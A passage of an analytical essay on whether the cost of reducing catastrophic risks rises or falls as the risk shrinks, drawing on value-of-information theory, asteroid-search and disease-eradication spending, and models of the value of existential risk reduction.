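*r* = 1% · (1 − *q*⁵)

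Raising *q* from 50% to 60% lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points, while raising it from 90% to 100% lowers it by 0.41. If every ten-point increase in *q* cost the same, the last would be almost nine times as cost-effective as the first.

But perfecting a task is usually harder than making it somewhat better. Suppose instead that each $10 billion halves the failure rate of every task, starting from 50%. The first four halvings then reduce the risk by 0.21, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.13. Returns increase only until about half of the original risk has gone. Once the tasks are reliable, *q*⁵ is close to 1 − 5(1 − *q*), so the risk is roughly the sum of their failure rates, and the value of improving one task no longer depends much on the others.

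Inputs can also depend on each other less strictly. In the forum post's model, output is the square root of capital times labour. With 20 units of labour and only half a unit of capital, the risk is 0.08%, and another half unit of capital lowers it to 0.0004%. It would take 20 more units of labour to lower it as much. So even when the risk is very low, fixing a shortage of one input can halve it several times at little cost, though each percentage point removed is still expensive. With half a unit of labour instead of 20, the same extra capital removes almost 90 times as many points, because the risk starts at 31%.

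### When a little information changes nothing

Research can lower a risk by showing people which precautions to take, but a small amount of research may not change what anyone does. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz turned this observation into a theorem in 1984.

As an example, suppose that a threat has a 5% chance of being real, and that it will cause a catastrophe if it is. A government would take a cheap precaution, which halves the risk, if it thought that the chance was above 10%. Above 50%, it would build a full defence, which removes the risk. At 5% it does nothing. It can pay for a test that gives the right answer with probability *a*, whether or not the threat is real. After a warning, the chance that the threat is real is

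0.05*a* / [0.05*a* + 0.95(1 − *a*)]

A warning from a test that is right 60% of the time raises the chance from 5% to 7%, so the government still does nothing. Once the accuracy passes 68%, a warning leads the government to take the precaution, and the overall risk drops from 5% to 3.3%. The risk then falls only slowly as accuracy improves, until at 95% a warning leads the government to build the full defence and the risk drops from 2.6% to 0.25%.

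If the government's thresholds for action stay the same, a smaller initial risk widens the range of accuracy over which the test is useless. With an initial risk of 0.5%, the test would have to be right about 96% of the time before a warning led the government to take even the cheap precaution. The range would be narrower if the government acted at lower probabilities because so much was at stake.

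The theorem also covers decisions that people can adjust in small steps. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates it for a number θ that measures the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning none. For finitely many possible states of the world and finitely many signals, the theorem has two main conditions. First, the probabilities of the signals must change smoothly as θ rises from zero. Second, the best decision must change continuously from the one that people would make without information, whatever signal they receive.

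Under these conditions, the marginal value of information is zero at θ = 0. A small rise in θ makes some signals more likely and others less likely, but these changes add up to zero and people start out making the same decision after every signal, so the changes alone gain nothing. People may also adjust their decision slightly, but it was already the best choice given what they knew, so a slight adjustment gains almost nothing. If information is ever useful, its marginal value must therefore rise from zero, so returns increase over some range.

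Chade and Schlee give examples in which the result fails. Someone who is exactly undecided between two options can benefit from even slight evidence. Information can also be valuable from the start if it arrives quickly enough. In one of their examples, a small effort has a small chance of revealing the truth and otherwise reveals nothing, so the first bit of effort has a positive marginal value. Cotton-Barratt's research problems are similar because each dollar has some chance of producing a complete solution.

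*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* defines a measure of how fast information arrives at the start. If the measure is zero, the first small amount of information has no marginal value, whatever a person's preferences, but if it is positive, some preferences would make that information worth having.

Critics have asked whether the result depends on how economists measure information. Chade and Schlee show that if the first unit has a positive cost, the combined problem of value and cost stays non-concave however the units are relabelled. But the result does depend on what information more spending buys. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures information by how far it can be expected to move someone's beliefs. If people get the most useful information of each amount, its marginal value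 is positive at the start and never rises. If they get the least useful information, its marginal value almost always starts at zero.

In the example, the government might spend a tenth of the price of a perfect test on a one-in-ten chance of a conclusive answer, instead of on a weak test. That would lower the expected risk from 5% to 4.5%, and spending each further tenth of the price this way would lower it by the same amount. So the initial spending is useless partly because it buys weak evidence. This is a more serious obstacle where conclusive evidence isn't available, as may be true of catastrophes that have never happened.

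Another natural measure of information is the number of independent observations. *The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) uses it for a choice between two possible states of the world, and finds that the marginal value of information starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. The smallest amount worth buying costs, on average, more than 2.5% of what is at stake. *The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) finds that the value of another observation eventually falls exponentially.

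Before that, however, returns can increase more than once. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* shows that returns can increase at each point where more information changes what someone would do. The government's test has two such points, at accuracies of 68% and 95%, and the risk is already much lower when the test reaches the second.

Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than apart. *All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) gives an example with three possible states of the world, in which one source helps to identify the first state and another helps to identify the second. The first source is worthless alone because nothing it reveals would change the decision. But it often makes the first state unlikely, which leaves mainly the second and third states to tell apart. The second source is good at distinguishing those, so its value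 rises by 25%.

Shah and colleagues prove that one source can lower the value of another only if it can change the decision by itself. With different starting beliefs in the same example, both sources help with the same choice, and consulting one cuts the value of the other by 96%. A research programme may therefore have increasing returns while early findings narrow down the possibilities, and diminishing returns once they have largely settled what to do.

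### Learning and cheaper technology

People often get better at making something as they make more of it. In the standard model of learning by doing, each doubling of total output lowers the cost of a unit by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 20% and the first unit costs *c*, the *n*th costs *c* · *n*^(−0.32).

Falling unit costs could make risk reduction cheaper, but the effect is weak compared with the usual reasons for rising costs. If every 100 units of a safeguard halve the remaining risk, which starts at 16%, the cost per percentage point falls only for the first 46 units, which bring the risk to 11.6%. Between the 100th unit and the 400th, the cost of a unit falls by 36%, but each unit removes only an eighth as much risk. The cost per percentage point therefore rises fivefold, although the cost of each halving keeps falling.

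Learning lowers the cost per percentage point more when every unit removes the same number of points. If a government is making a hundred similar laboratories safe, and each contributes equally to a small risk of an accident, making the last one safe removes about as much risk as making the first one safe. The cost per point then falls by 20% with every doubling of the number of laboratories made safe.

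Technology developed for other purposes can also lower the cost, even if no one spends money on safety. If the cost of halving a risk falls by 7% a year, a society that halves the risk once a decade pays roughly the same per percentage point of risk reduction each time. If it halves the risk more often, the price per point rises over time, and if it does so less often, the price falls.

Learning by doing is a reason to start early, because the savings come only after some of the work is done, whereas outside progress is a reason to wait, unless it also makes the danger worse.

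### Why the best choice may be all or nothing

In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced the standard economic model of spending to make a loss less likely, which they called self-protection. For someone who cares only about average costs, the problem is to choose the spending *x* that minimises

*r*(*x*) · *L* + *x*

where *L* is the size of the loss. The usual answer is to keep spending until one more dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly a dollar. For this to be the cheapest point, returns must be diminishing, at least near that point. If returns are increasing there, it is a point of maximum cost.

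Bartel (1974), in *An Analysis of Firm Demand for Protection Against Crime*, applies Ehrlich and Becker's framework to firms that hire guards. She assumes, rather than shows, that returns to protection diminish, and explains in a footnote that the mathematics of finding a maximum requires this.

Suppose each additional dollar reduces the risk by more than the last, until the risk is zero. The risk starts at 10%, and spending *x* billion dollars lowers it to 10% · (1 − *x*²/100), so $10 billion eliminates it. The first $5 billion removes 2.5 percentage points and the second removes 7.5. If the loss would be $300 billion, the expected loss with no protection is $30 billion. Under the usual rule, spending would stop at $1.7 billion, where the total cost is $30.8 billion, higher than at any other level of spending. Spending the full $10 billion brings the total cost down to $10 billion. In this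 example, the best choice is to spend nothing if the loss would be less than $100 billion, and the full $10 billion if it would be more.

An S-shaped curve has a similar effect. On the curve in the first table, the average cost of removing a hundredth of a percentage point is lowest, at roughly $370 million, after about $28 billion of spending. A planner who would pay less than that for each hundredth should spend nothing, and one who would pay more should spend at least $28 billion. That much spending brings the risk down to about 0.2%, where the marginal cost is already rising. So a well-informed planner with enough money never stops where the next reduction would cost less than the last. Spending is more likely to stop there when budgets are small, or when many separate funders each pay for only a part.

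All-or-nothing choices don't prove that costs fall, because they can also result from how a decision-maker judges risk. Chong's model has rising marginal costs throughout, but he considers a decision-maker who uses Value-at-Risk, a measure that ignores losses whose probability is below a chosen threshold. Under this measure, the best plan may be to lower the probability just to the threshold, reduce only the size of the loss, or do nothing.

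Risk aversion can also complicate the choice. Peter (2025), in *The Self-Protection Problem*, notes that the benefit of spending may not have a single peak even when there is only one possible loss, and *Safety in Numbers?* describes this difficulty as general to protection problems. Fagart and Fluet (2013) showed that the difficulty goes away if each halving of the risk costs at least as much as the last and people do not become more risk-averse as they get richer. Diminishing returns per percentage point are not enough to guarantee a single peak.

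### Can costs still fall when the risk is small?

A common reply to all these arguments is that increasing returns occur only in the first part of spending. Bartel makes a version of this reply about security guards. Hiring a guard could make the owner's own policing more effective, because the two can divide the work, but she expects this to matter only when a firm first uses guards. She also notes that firms can't always hire a guard for exactly as long as they want. A small shop might want one for fifteen minutes in every hour, which no contract allows, although several shops could share a guard.

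If no finite sum can eliminate a risk, the marginal cost of reducing it must rise at some point. Suppose that a risk is 1% and the next hundredth of a percentage point costs $1 billion to remove. If the marginal cost never rose above that, at most $100 billion would eliminate the risk.

Costs can therefore fall all the way to zero only for a danger that people can end, such as by perfectly closing every route to a weapon or by eradicating a disease. Eradication also ends much of the cost of controlling the disease. Most of the safeguards in the previous section leave some risk, however many of them there are.

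Mathematically, the cost of each further reduction could still be falling when the risk is already small. On the S-shaped curve, it falls until a 1% risk is down to 0.5%, and a risk that started at 0.01% could follow the same pattern, with the cost falling until the risk reaches 0.005%. The case for rising costs is much stronger when a risk is small because of earlier spending on the same kind of safeguard. By then the set-up costs have been paid, the separate tasks are mostly reliable, and most of the gains from learning have already happened. But a new kind of safeguard may have its own set-up costs, so returns could increase again when somebody starts to build it.

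The next reduction can also cost less for a funder with a small budget, if that budget completes a project that others have mostly paid for. Suppose three projects each cost $10 billion, have no effect until they are complete, and then remove 8, 4 and 2 percentage points from a 16% risk. A government that pays for whole projects, starting with the best, spends $1.25 billion per point on the first, $2.5 billion on the second and $5 billion on the third. A donor who provides the last $1 billion of the third project removes 2 points for $0.5 billion each, less than the government paid per point on any project, but only because others have already paid the first $9 billion.

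## What happened to costs when programmes pushed a danger close to zero?

Few programmes have records of both their spending and the danger that remained. Searches for dangerous asteroids and campaigns to eradicate diseases are the best examples. In both, the last part of the danger has usually cost far more to remove than the first. But eradicating a disease can end the cost of controlling it, which adds to the value of the last step.

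### Asteroids over a kilometre wide

An asteroid more than 1 km wide could cause a worldwide catastrophe if it hit the Earth. To find out whether one will, astronomers photograph the sky repeatedly, pick out the objects that move, and calculate where their orbits will take them over the next century. NASA's first goal was to find 90% of these large objects by the end of 2008.

The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) estimated that about 940 large near-Earth asteroids exist. Astronomers had already found just under 800 of them, or nearly 85%, and none of those will hit the Earth within a century. The report put NASA's spending on the work at only about $4 million a year. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 found and about 50 left to find.

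The search found about 75 more large asteroids in fifteen years, even though its budget grew about tenfold. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) puts the 2025 budget at $41 million. Much of that money pays for other work, including the search for smaller asteroids, so not all of it went to finding the last 75. But large, bright asteroids that often cross the night sky are easy to find early, while those that appear close to the Sun are difficult or impossible to see.

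Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, estimates that the search for these objects had cost about $600 million by 2019. The search lowered the estimated risk of an impact in the next century by an asteroid 1–10 km wide from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000. Extrapolating from past spending, Newberry assumes that finding the rest of these asteroids would cost $1.2 billion. The table uses these estimates to calculate the cost of removing 0.01 percentage points of impact risk.

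| Stage of the search | Risk of impact per century | Cost | Cost per hundredth of a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km, so far | From 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000 | $600 million | $0.31 billion |
| 1–10 km, the rest | From 1 in 120,000 to about zero | $1.2 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Over 10 km, so far | From 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million | The same $600 million | $91 billion |
| Over 10 km, the rest | From 1 in 150 million to about zero | The same $1.2 billion | $18 trillion |

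For asteroids 1–10 km wide, the price of removing a given amount of risk rises 46-fold, though both cost estimates behind that figure are rough. Newberry also mentions a 2013 estimate of only $70 million for the search, which would make the early price even lower. The $1.2 billion estimate for finding the rest could be much too high, but the search so far has removed 23 times as much risk as remains, so finding the rest would have to cost no more than $26 million to match the early price.

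It is less clear whether the cost of halving the risk has risen, because Newberry says only that the risk could fall to near zero. The first $600 million halved the risk about four and a half times, at roughly $130 million per halving. If the next $1.2 billion removed 90% of the remaining risk, each halving would cost about $360 million. If it removed 99.8%, each would cost about the same as before.

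Newberry points out that, if the best models of the asteroid population are right, astronomers have already found every asteroid over 1 km, and the remaining risk reflects doubt about the models. NASA, however, estimates that 50 are still to be found. The National Research Council warned that the models become less reliable as a survey passes 90% completion, because the last asteroids tend to have unusual orbits. At this stage, some of the money goes towards checking that none are left.

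Comets limit how much the asteroid search can reduce the total risk of a catastrophic impact. Newberry puts the risk of a catastrophic comet impact at about 1 in 120,000 per century, similar to the risk from the remaining asteroids. Comets spend most of their time far from the Sun, where telescopes can rarely detect them. Finding every remaining asteroid would therefore only halve the combined risk.

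These prices cover only the search for asteroids. The estimated risk fell because astronomers learned that the asteroids they found will miss. If they had found one that was going to hit, someone would still have had to deflect it or prepare for the impact. Newberry assumes that an early warning gives at least a 5% chance of averting the damage. At 5%, averting the damage would cost twenty times the price in the table at every stage, so the price would still rise by the same factor from one stage to the next.

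### Asteroids over 140 metres wide

In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An asteroid of this size could devastate a region. NASA had found 24% of them by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. At that pace, about two percentage points a year, NASA would reach 90% in the late 2040s.

NASA counted 11,373 of these asteroids in August 2025 and estimated that about 14,000 were still missing, which means about 45% had been found. In February 2026, NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the share at about 40% (The Washington Times, 2026). Astronomers knew of 40,792 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes by then, according to the *Newsletter February 2026* from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre (2026).

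More money does not always buy proportionally more safety here. In 2010 the National Research Council described what the United States could do with three annual budgets:

| Annual budget | What it would buy |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Existing surveys, radar observations and some research, but the 90% goal would never be reached |
| $50 million | A ground-based facility that would probably reach the goal by 2030, with full funding for about four years |
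| $250 million | A faster and more reliable survey, plus a space mission to test deflection, in under a decade |

If reaching 90% is all that matters, the first $10 million brings no benefit until another $40 million is spent. A set-up cost like this can make returns increase. But each asteroid found lowers the estimated risk, so the smaller budget still has some value. The committee considered its underlying cost estimates too crude to use in reaching its conclusions.

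NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that can find dark asteroids by detecting their heat. It should find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres within five years of operation, and NASA aims to reach 90% in ten to twelve. In 2022, NASA raised its cost estimate from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028, because of funding constraints.

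The project was still within that budget and schedule in July 2026, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), a review of the agency's major projects by Congress's auditors. But it was short of reserves and had moved $35 million forward from the next year's budget. Engineers had found faults in the detectors and problems with a test chamber. The project might also now need three observations of each object, instead of two, to track its orbit well enough.

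Finding one of these smaller asteroids is cheaper than finding a large one. The early search cost almost $700,000 for each asteroid over 1 km. If NEO Surveyor alone raised the share of 140-metre asteroids found from 45% to 90%, it would cost about $140,000 for each asteroid it found. But each smaller asteroid carries far less risk, so the cost per unit of risk removed can rise even while the cost per asteroid falls.

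Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, estimated that with existing telescopes alone, the remaining risk from impacts in 2023 would be about 180 casualties a year. This is a long-run average, since most years have none and a rare large impact could kill billions. A new search costing between $750 million and $2 billion would lower the average to fewer than 80.

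Newberry's figures imply that the search for large asteroids cut expected deaths from about 3,800 a year to about 160, so the first $600 million cost about $165,000 for each expected death a year that it removed. On the estimates by Stokes and colleagues, the next search would cost up to $7.5–20 million for each expected casualty a year, or roughly 45 to 120 times as much.

Most of that benefit would come from finding large asteroids rather than 140-metre ones. Stokes and colleagues attribute 95% of the remaining risk to large impacts that would disrupt the global climate. A search designed for small asteroids would also find most of the large ones that earlier telescopes missed, so the new telescope is partly a better tool for the original search.

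A more recent model gives a different result for which asteroids are most dangerous. In an article from the University of Virginia Darden School of Business, the decision scientist Asa Palley explains that asteroids over 500 metres wide now pose less total danger than those of 140 metres or less, because astronomers have found almost all of the large ones. If that is right, a survey that stops at 140 metres would leave much of the danger in place.

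Palley and colleagues compared two telescopes for finding asteroids. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, at $700 million, would be worth its cost if society values saving a life at more than $1.18 million. Adding NEO Surveyor, at a further $800 million, would be worth it only if that value is above $3 million. The second telescope costs more per life saved because the first would already have found many of the same asteroids. At NASA's current estimate of $1.6 billion, NEO Surveyor's threshold would be at least $6 million per life, which is below the $14.2 million at which a US road safety agency values a life.

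### Why asteroid protection looks so expensive per point

The smaller a risk is to begin with, the more it costs to remove each percentage point. If a programme costs *C* and removes a share *s* of a starting risk *r₀*, the average price per point is

*C* / (*s* · *r₀*)

In Newberry's estimates, the same $600 million search removed 96% of the risk from asteroids 1–10 km wide and 99% of the risk from larger ones. Each percentage point of absolute risk removed cost about 290 times as much for the larger asteroids because the risk from them was 300 times smaller before the search, not because of diminishing returns.

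This also explains the $58 billion a year that AI Impacts gives as the price of asteroid defence per hundredth of a percentage point. AI Impacts assumes that the United States would pay the $250 million annual budget from the National Research Council every year from 2015 to 2100. It puts the chance of an extinction-level impact at 1 in 100 million a year, or 0.000086% over the period, and assumes that the programme would prevent half of such impacts. So $250 million a year would remove 0.000043 percentage points of risk. A hundredth of a point is about 230 times that reduction, and 230 times $250 million is roughly $58 billion.

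Asteroid defence could not reduce risk by that hundredth of a point, because the whole risk from asteroids is less than a hundredth of that size. The figure only serves to compare asteroid defence with other programmes.

It also depends on how long the programme lasts and how much risk is left. The National Research Council expected the programme to need $250 million a year for less than a decade, and ending it after ten years would cut the total cost by almost 90%. But AI Impacts uses the long-run average rate of impacts, although astronomers had already ruled out nearly all of the largest asteroids. With Newberry's figure of 1 in 150 million per century for the remaining risk, the price would be about 150 times as high. AI Impacts also notes that most of the money would pay for protection against smaller and more frequent impacts, so counting all of it as the cost of preventing extinction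 overstates that cost.

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) made a similar calculation for a system to find and deflect asteroids over the next century. The system would cost $20 billion and halve an extinction risk of one in a million. That comes to $4 trillion for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed, close to the $5 trillion that AI Impacts' annual figure adds up to by 2100. Matheny still considered the system good value, because extinction would also prevent all future human lives.

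The price is higher still for the largest asteroids that astronomers may have missed. Using Newberry's report, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that spending $1.2 billion to find every remaining asteroid over 10 km wide would lower the risk of extinction in the next century by 1 in 300 billion (Thornley 2022, *Paper summary*). The estimate uses three of Newberry's assumptions: a 1 in 150 million chance of an impact, a 1% chance that the impact would cause extinction, and a 5% chance that a warning would prevent it. By the same method, the first $600 million lowered the risk by about 1 in 3 billion, so the remaining work would cost about 200 times as much per unit of risk reduction.

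Under the assumptions behind Newberry's first estimate, the cost per life saved would rise from $18,000 for the search so far to $3.6 million for the remaining work. Newberry's own figure for the remaining work is only $1,800 because it treats 1 in 150 million as the chance of extinction itself and assumes that finding an asteroid is enough to prevent the damage. For asteroids 1–10 km wide, Newberry's estimates rise from $31,600 to $75,000 per life, but the second would be about $1.5 million if a warning still had only a 5% chance of averting the damage.

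### The last cases of a disease

Disease campaigns can measure the remaining danger more directly, because health workers can count cases. Most of the figures below are estimates by the World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners.

| Disease | Cases a year near the start | Recent cases a year | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 10–15 million (1967) | None since 1978 | About $300 million from 1967 to 1979, or $23 million a year |
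| Polio | 350,000 (1988) | 99 from the wild virus (2024) | More than $20 billion since 1988, and recently about $1 billion a year |
| Guinea worm | 3.5 million (1986) | 15 (2024) | Recently tens of millions of dollars a year |

Costs rose most steeply for polio. By 2001, annual cases of wild polio had fallen from 350,000 to fewer than 500. Even if the campaign had spent $4 billion by then, which is probably too high, that would be about $11,000 for each annual case removed. The next $16 billion or more removed fewer than 400 annual cases, at over $40 million each. Progress has also reversed at times. Cases worldwide rose from six in 2021 to 99 in 2024, almost entirely in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

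Guinea worm is a parasite that people catch by drinking water containing infected water fleas. Campaigns cut cases by more than 99.9% with cheap measures such as cloth filters and keeping infected people out of ponds. But the number of human cases then stayed between 13 and 15 a year from 2021 to 2024, despite continued spending. Researchers had found that dogs and other animals also carried the worm, so measures aimed at people alone could not eliminate it.

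The last polio cases are expensive partly because they tend to be in hard-to-reach places. In Pakistan and Afghanistan, vaccinators face armed conflict, distrust and families who are often on the move. Much of the work also doesn't shrink with the number of cases. Health workers must investigate every child with sudden paralysis, whatever the cause, to be confident that polio has gone from a country. Worldwide, they carry out more than 100,000 of these investigations a year.

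Dividing the spending by the fall in cases leaves out the cases that would return if the work stopped. WHO has warned that failing to finish polio eradication could bring back as many as 200,000 cases a year within a decade. If $1 billion a year prevents that many, each case prevented costs $5,000, less than half the early cost. Holding polio at its present level may therefore be fairly good value even though reducing it further is very expensive, because most of the money protects existing gains.

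### When the last step pays for the whole

Reducing a danger to exactly zero can be worth far more than the benefit of preventing the last few cases. When smallpox disappeared, countries could stop vaccinating against it and checking travellers for it, and could close their special smallpox hospitals. WHO's history of the campaign puts the savings at more than $1 billion a year. The whole campaign cost about $300 million, so those savings covered it in less than four months.

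The economist Scott Barrett treats these savings as a dividend that only eradication can provide. A country that keeps a disease rare has to go on spending for as long as the disease exists anywhere, but if every country eradicates it, the spending can stop for good.

Suppose that controlling a disease costs $50 million a year and still leaves a hundred cases a year. A final campaign would cost $500 million and end the disease. At an interest rate of 5%, paying $50 million a year forever is equivalent to paying $1 billion today, so the campaign would save $500 million overall, even before counting the cases it prevents. Dividing the campaign's cost by the hundred annual cases gives $5 million per case, which looks far too expensive because it leaves out the money saved on control.

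The campaign would save much less if it only got close to zero. If it left one case a year, the control programme would have to continue, and the $500 million would have bought a reduction of only 99 cases. When eradication is possible, finishing the job or settling for a cheaper level of control can therefore make more sense than spending heavily and stopping just short.

Eradication can succeed at a finite cost because a campaign does not have to protect everyone. If each person with smallpox would infect five others in a population with no immunity, making more than 80% immune brings the average below one, and the disease dies out. In general, the share that has to be immune is

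1 − 1/*R*

where *R* is the number of people that each case would infect if nobody were immune. Smallpox teams often managed with less by finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it.

Eradication is also a weakest-link good in Hirshleifer's sense, because a single country where the disease survives can reinfect the rest. Barrett emphasises that countries' incentives can therefore differ. Rich countries that had already eliminated smallpox gained a great deal when they could stop vaccinating. A poor country with few cases and more urgent health problems may gain much less from the last step, even if the world gains enormously, so other countries may have to pay for that step. International sources provided about a third of the money for smallpox eradication.

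### Why polio has not followed smallpox

Smallpox was unusually easy to track because almost everyone who caught it developed a visible rash. Health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people around the patient. Polio is harder to track because most infected people have no symptoms, and only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. By the time a child is paralysed, the virus may have spread to hundreds of others.

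Smallpox vaccination was also simpler. One dose gave lasting protection, and the dried vaccine survived in hot climates. Children need several doses of oral polio vaccine, and in crowded places with poor sanitation they may need many more. Vaccinators therefore have to return to the same homes repeatedly, which is especially difficult during conflict.

The savings at the end will also be smaller for polio, because much of the expense could continue after eradication. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread among unvaccinated people and occasionally regain the ability to paralyse. Such outbreaks caused more than a thousand cases in 2020. Countries will have to stop using the oral vaccine once the wild virus is gone, but many will want to keep using the injected vaccine, which contains no live virus and costs more per dose. Countries will also have to keep looking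 for outbreaks.

These difficulties make polio eradication worse value than smallpox eradication, but it may still be worthwhile. That depends on how many cases would return under a cheaper control programme, how much vaccination would continue after eradication, and how likely the final campaign is to succeed. If the final campaign in the earlier example cost $500 million but had only a 40% chance of success, its expected savings would be $400 million, so it would be worthwhile only if preventing the cases was worth more than the remaining $100 million.

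### Can other risks reach a permanent zero?

The savings from eradication last only if the danger stays away, and smallpox could still return. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold the virus. In 2018, Canadian researchers described making a related virus, horsepox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company, for about $100,000. The old vaccination programmes have ended, but some governments still spend money on keeping large stocks of smallpox vaccine in case the disease returns.

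Asteroid catalogues also need upkeep, because their predictions are reliable for about a century and astronomers then have to check the orbits again. But tracking known asteroids is much cheaper than finding them, and people can't create new ones 10 km wide.

Dangers that come from human knowledge are less likely to stay at zero. A government can dismantle its nuclear weapons, but its engineers will still know how to build them. If the government has to keep inspecting factories forever, the last step towards zero saves much less than it did with smallpox. That step might even add to the cost, since a single hidden weapon would matter more when no one else had any.

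It would also be hard to tell how close such a risk was to zero. Polio workers can count cases, and asteroid researchers can estimate the rate of impacts from craters and from the asteroids they have found. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to count. Survival alone is weak evidence that the risk is low. Humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand years if the risk were 1% per century, and a 90% chance if it were 0.1%. A programme that cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% would have removed nine-tenths of it, but ten thousand years of survival could not confirm that it had worked.

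## Is a safer future worth enough to offset the rising cost?

Each reduction in a risk can cost more than the last and still be better value if its benefit grows faster than its cost. Whether this happens depends mainly on how long the reduction lasts and how dangerous later centuries are.

### A reduction that lasts one century

Suppose the risk is *r₁* in this century and *r* in every later one. Humanity completes this century with probability 1 − *r₁*, the next with probability (1 − *r₁*)(1 − *r*), and so on. Sittler adds up these probabilities to find the number of centuries that civilisation can expect to complete:

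*D* = (1 − *r₁*) · [1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …] = (1 − *r₁*)/*r*

*D* is 99 centuries if the risk is always 1% per century, and one century if it is always 50%. Dickens gives two centuries for the same 50% risk because he also counts the century in which the catastrophe happens. His figure is 1/*r*, which is always one more than Sittler's, so reducing the risk adds the same amount to both. Lowering the risk from 50% to 25% in every century raises Sittler's figure from one to three and Dickens's from two to four.

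Preventing a catastrophe is worth more when a long future would follow. If each later century carries a risk *r*, removing one percentage point from this century's risk adds an expected 0.01/*r* centuries. That is five years if *r* is 20%, and a century if *r* is 1%.

But a percentage point of risk is also harder to remove when few remain. Suppose the risk is *r* in every century, and a given effort removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. The expected duration rises from 1/*r* − 1 centuries to 1/*r* − 1 + *f*, so the gain is *f* centuries, whatever the value of *r*. The effort prevents a catastrophe with probability *fr*, and each catastrophe prevented adds 1/*r* centuries on average, so *r* cancels out.

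This cancellation comes from Ord's unpublished 2014 report, *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, which found the value of reducing the risk to be large but not overwhelming. Sittler's 2018 paper sets out the cancellation and quotes Ord's explanation that either there is not much future to save or the effort barely changes the chance of saving it, and that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

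Halving a 1% risk for one century adds half a century, not the fifty centuries Sittler gives. Fifty centuries is the gain from removing 50 percentage points of risk, which is impossible when the risk is 1%.

The cancellation applies when comparing the same effort in worlds with different levels of risk, but not to successive halvings of one century's risk in the same world. Suppose that the risk is 16% in every century and that each halving of this century's risk costs $10 billion. The first halving adds half a century to humanity's expected future, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. Later centuries stay at 16%, so each percentage point removed adds the same amount, about six years, while the cost per point doubles with each halving. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century. The value of safety therefore does not offset the rising cost per point when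 a reduction lasts for one century.

Dickens concluded from the cancellation that if removing a given fraction of the risk is worth the same in any century, it is better to invest the money now and spend a larger sum later. Another commenter, Pablo Stafforini, replied that there may be no later generation to spend it. But if the risk is 16% in every century, a return of 19% over the whole century would make up for the chance of losing the money. Stafforini's objection is stronger if this century is unusually dangerous.

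Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses the same model to question the importance of reducing existential risk. He gives each century a constant value *v*, so the expected value of the future is

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If every century has value *v* and carries the same risk, the expected value of the future is 4*v* at a risk of 20% per century and 999*v* at 0.1%. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*.

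In this model, a higher existential risk doesn't change the value of removing a given fraction of the risk, and it lowers the value of removing a given number of percentage points. Thorstad infers that pessimism about the risk weakens the case that reducing it is astronomically valuable, although people often cite high risk in support of that case. A project that removed a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a trillionth of a century's value, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

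The cancellation also depends on later centuries being no more valuable than this one. Thorstad considers a future in which value grows steadily, so the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth *fv*/*r*. A 10% cut is worth half as much as the present century if the risk is 20%, but fifty times as much if the risk is 0.2%.

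### A reduction that lasts

Reducing the risk in every later century is worth far more. Ord suggests that some measures could do this. Experience controlling nuclear arms might help with later weapons, for example, and stable institutions could deal with new dangers as they arise.

If a measure removes a fraction *f* of the risk in every century, the gain is

[*f*/(1 − *f*)] · *v*/*r*

For a halving, *f*/(1 − *f*) is 1, so the gain is 1/*r* centuries. Halving a 16% risk forever adds 6.25 centuries, halving the remaining 8% adds 12.5, and halving the remaining 4% adds 25. This is the basis of Dickens's claim that each halving is worth more than the last.

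The gains can still be modest when the risk is high. Thorstad calculates that lowering the risk in every future century from 20% to 18% is worth only five-ninths of a century, while lowering it to 2% is worth 45 centuries.

Dickens thinks most current work has only a temporary effect, because treaties break down and other protections weaken. He is about 60% confident of this and says it rests on intuition. He therefore suggests reforming political institutions to give weight to future generations and keep the risk low. But he sees only a one-in-three chance that extra work aimed explicitly at long-term risk is more cost-effective than work on short-term risk.

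Each halving of the risk is worth more than the one before only if the reduction lasts a very long time. The table starts from a risk of 16% per century and shows how many centuries each halving adds. When the protection ends, the risk goes back to 16%.

| Halving | Lasts 1 century | Lasts 10 centuries | Lasts 100 centuries | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 16% to 8% | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 6.25 |
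| From 8% to 4% | 0.25 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 12.5 |
| From 4% to 2% | 0.13 | 1.7 | 19.5 | 25 |
| From 2% to 1% | 0.06 | 1.0 | 21.5 | 50 |

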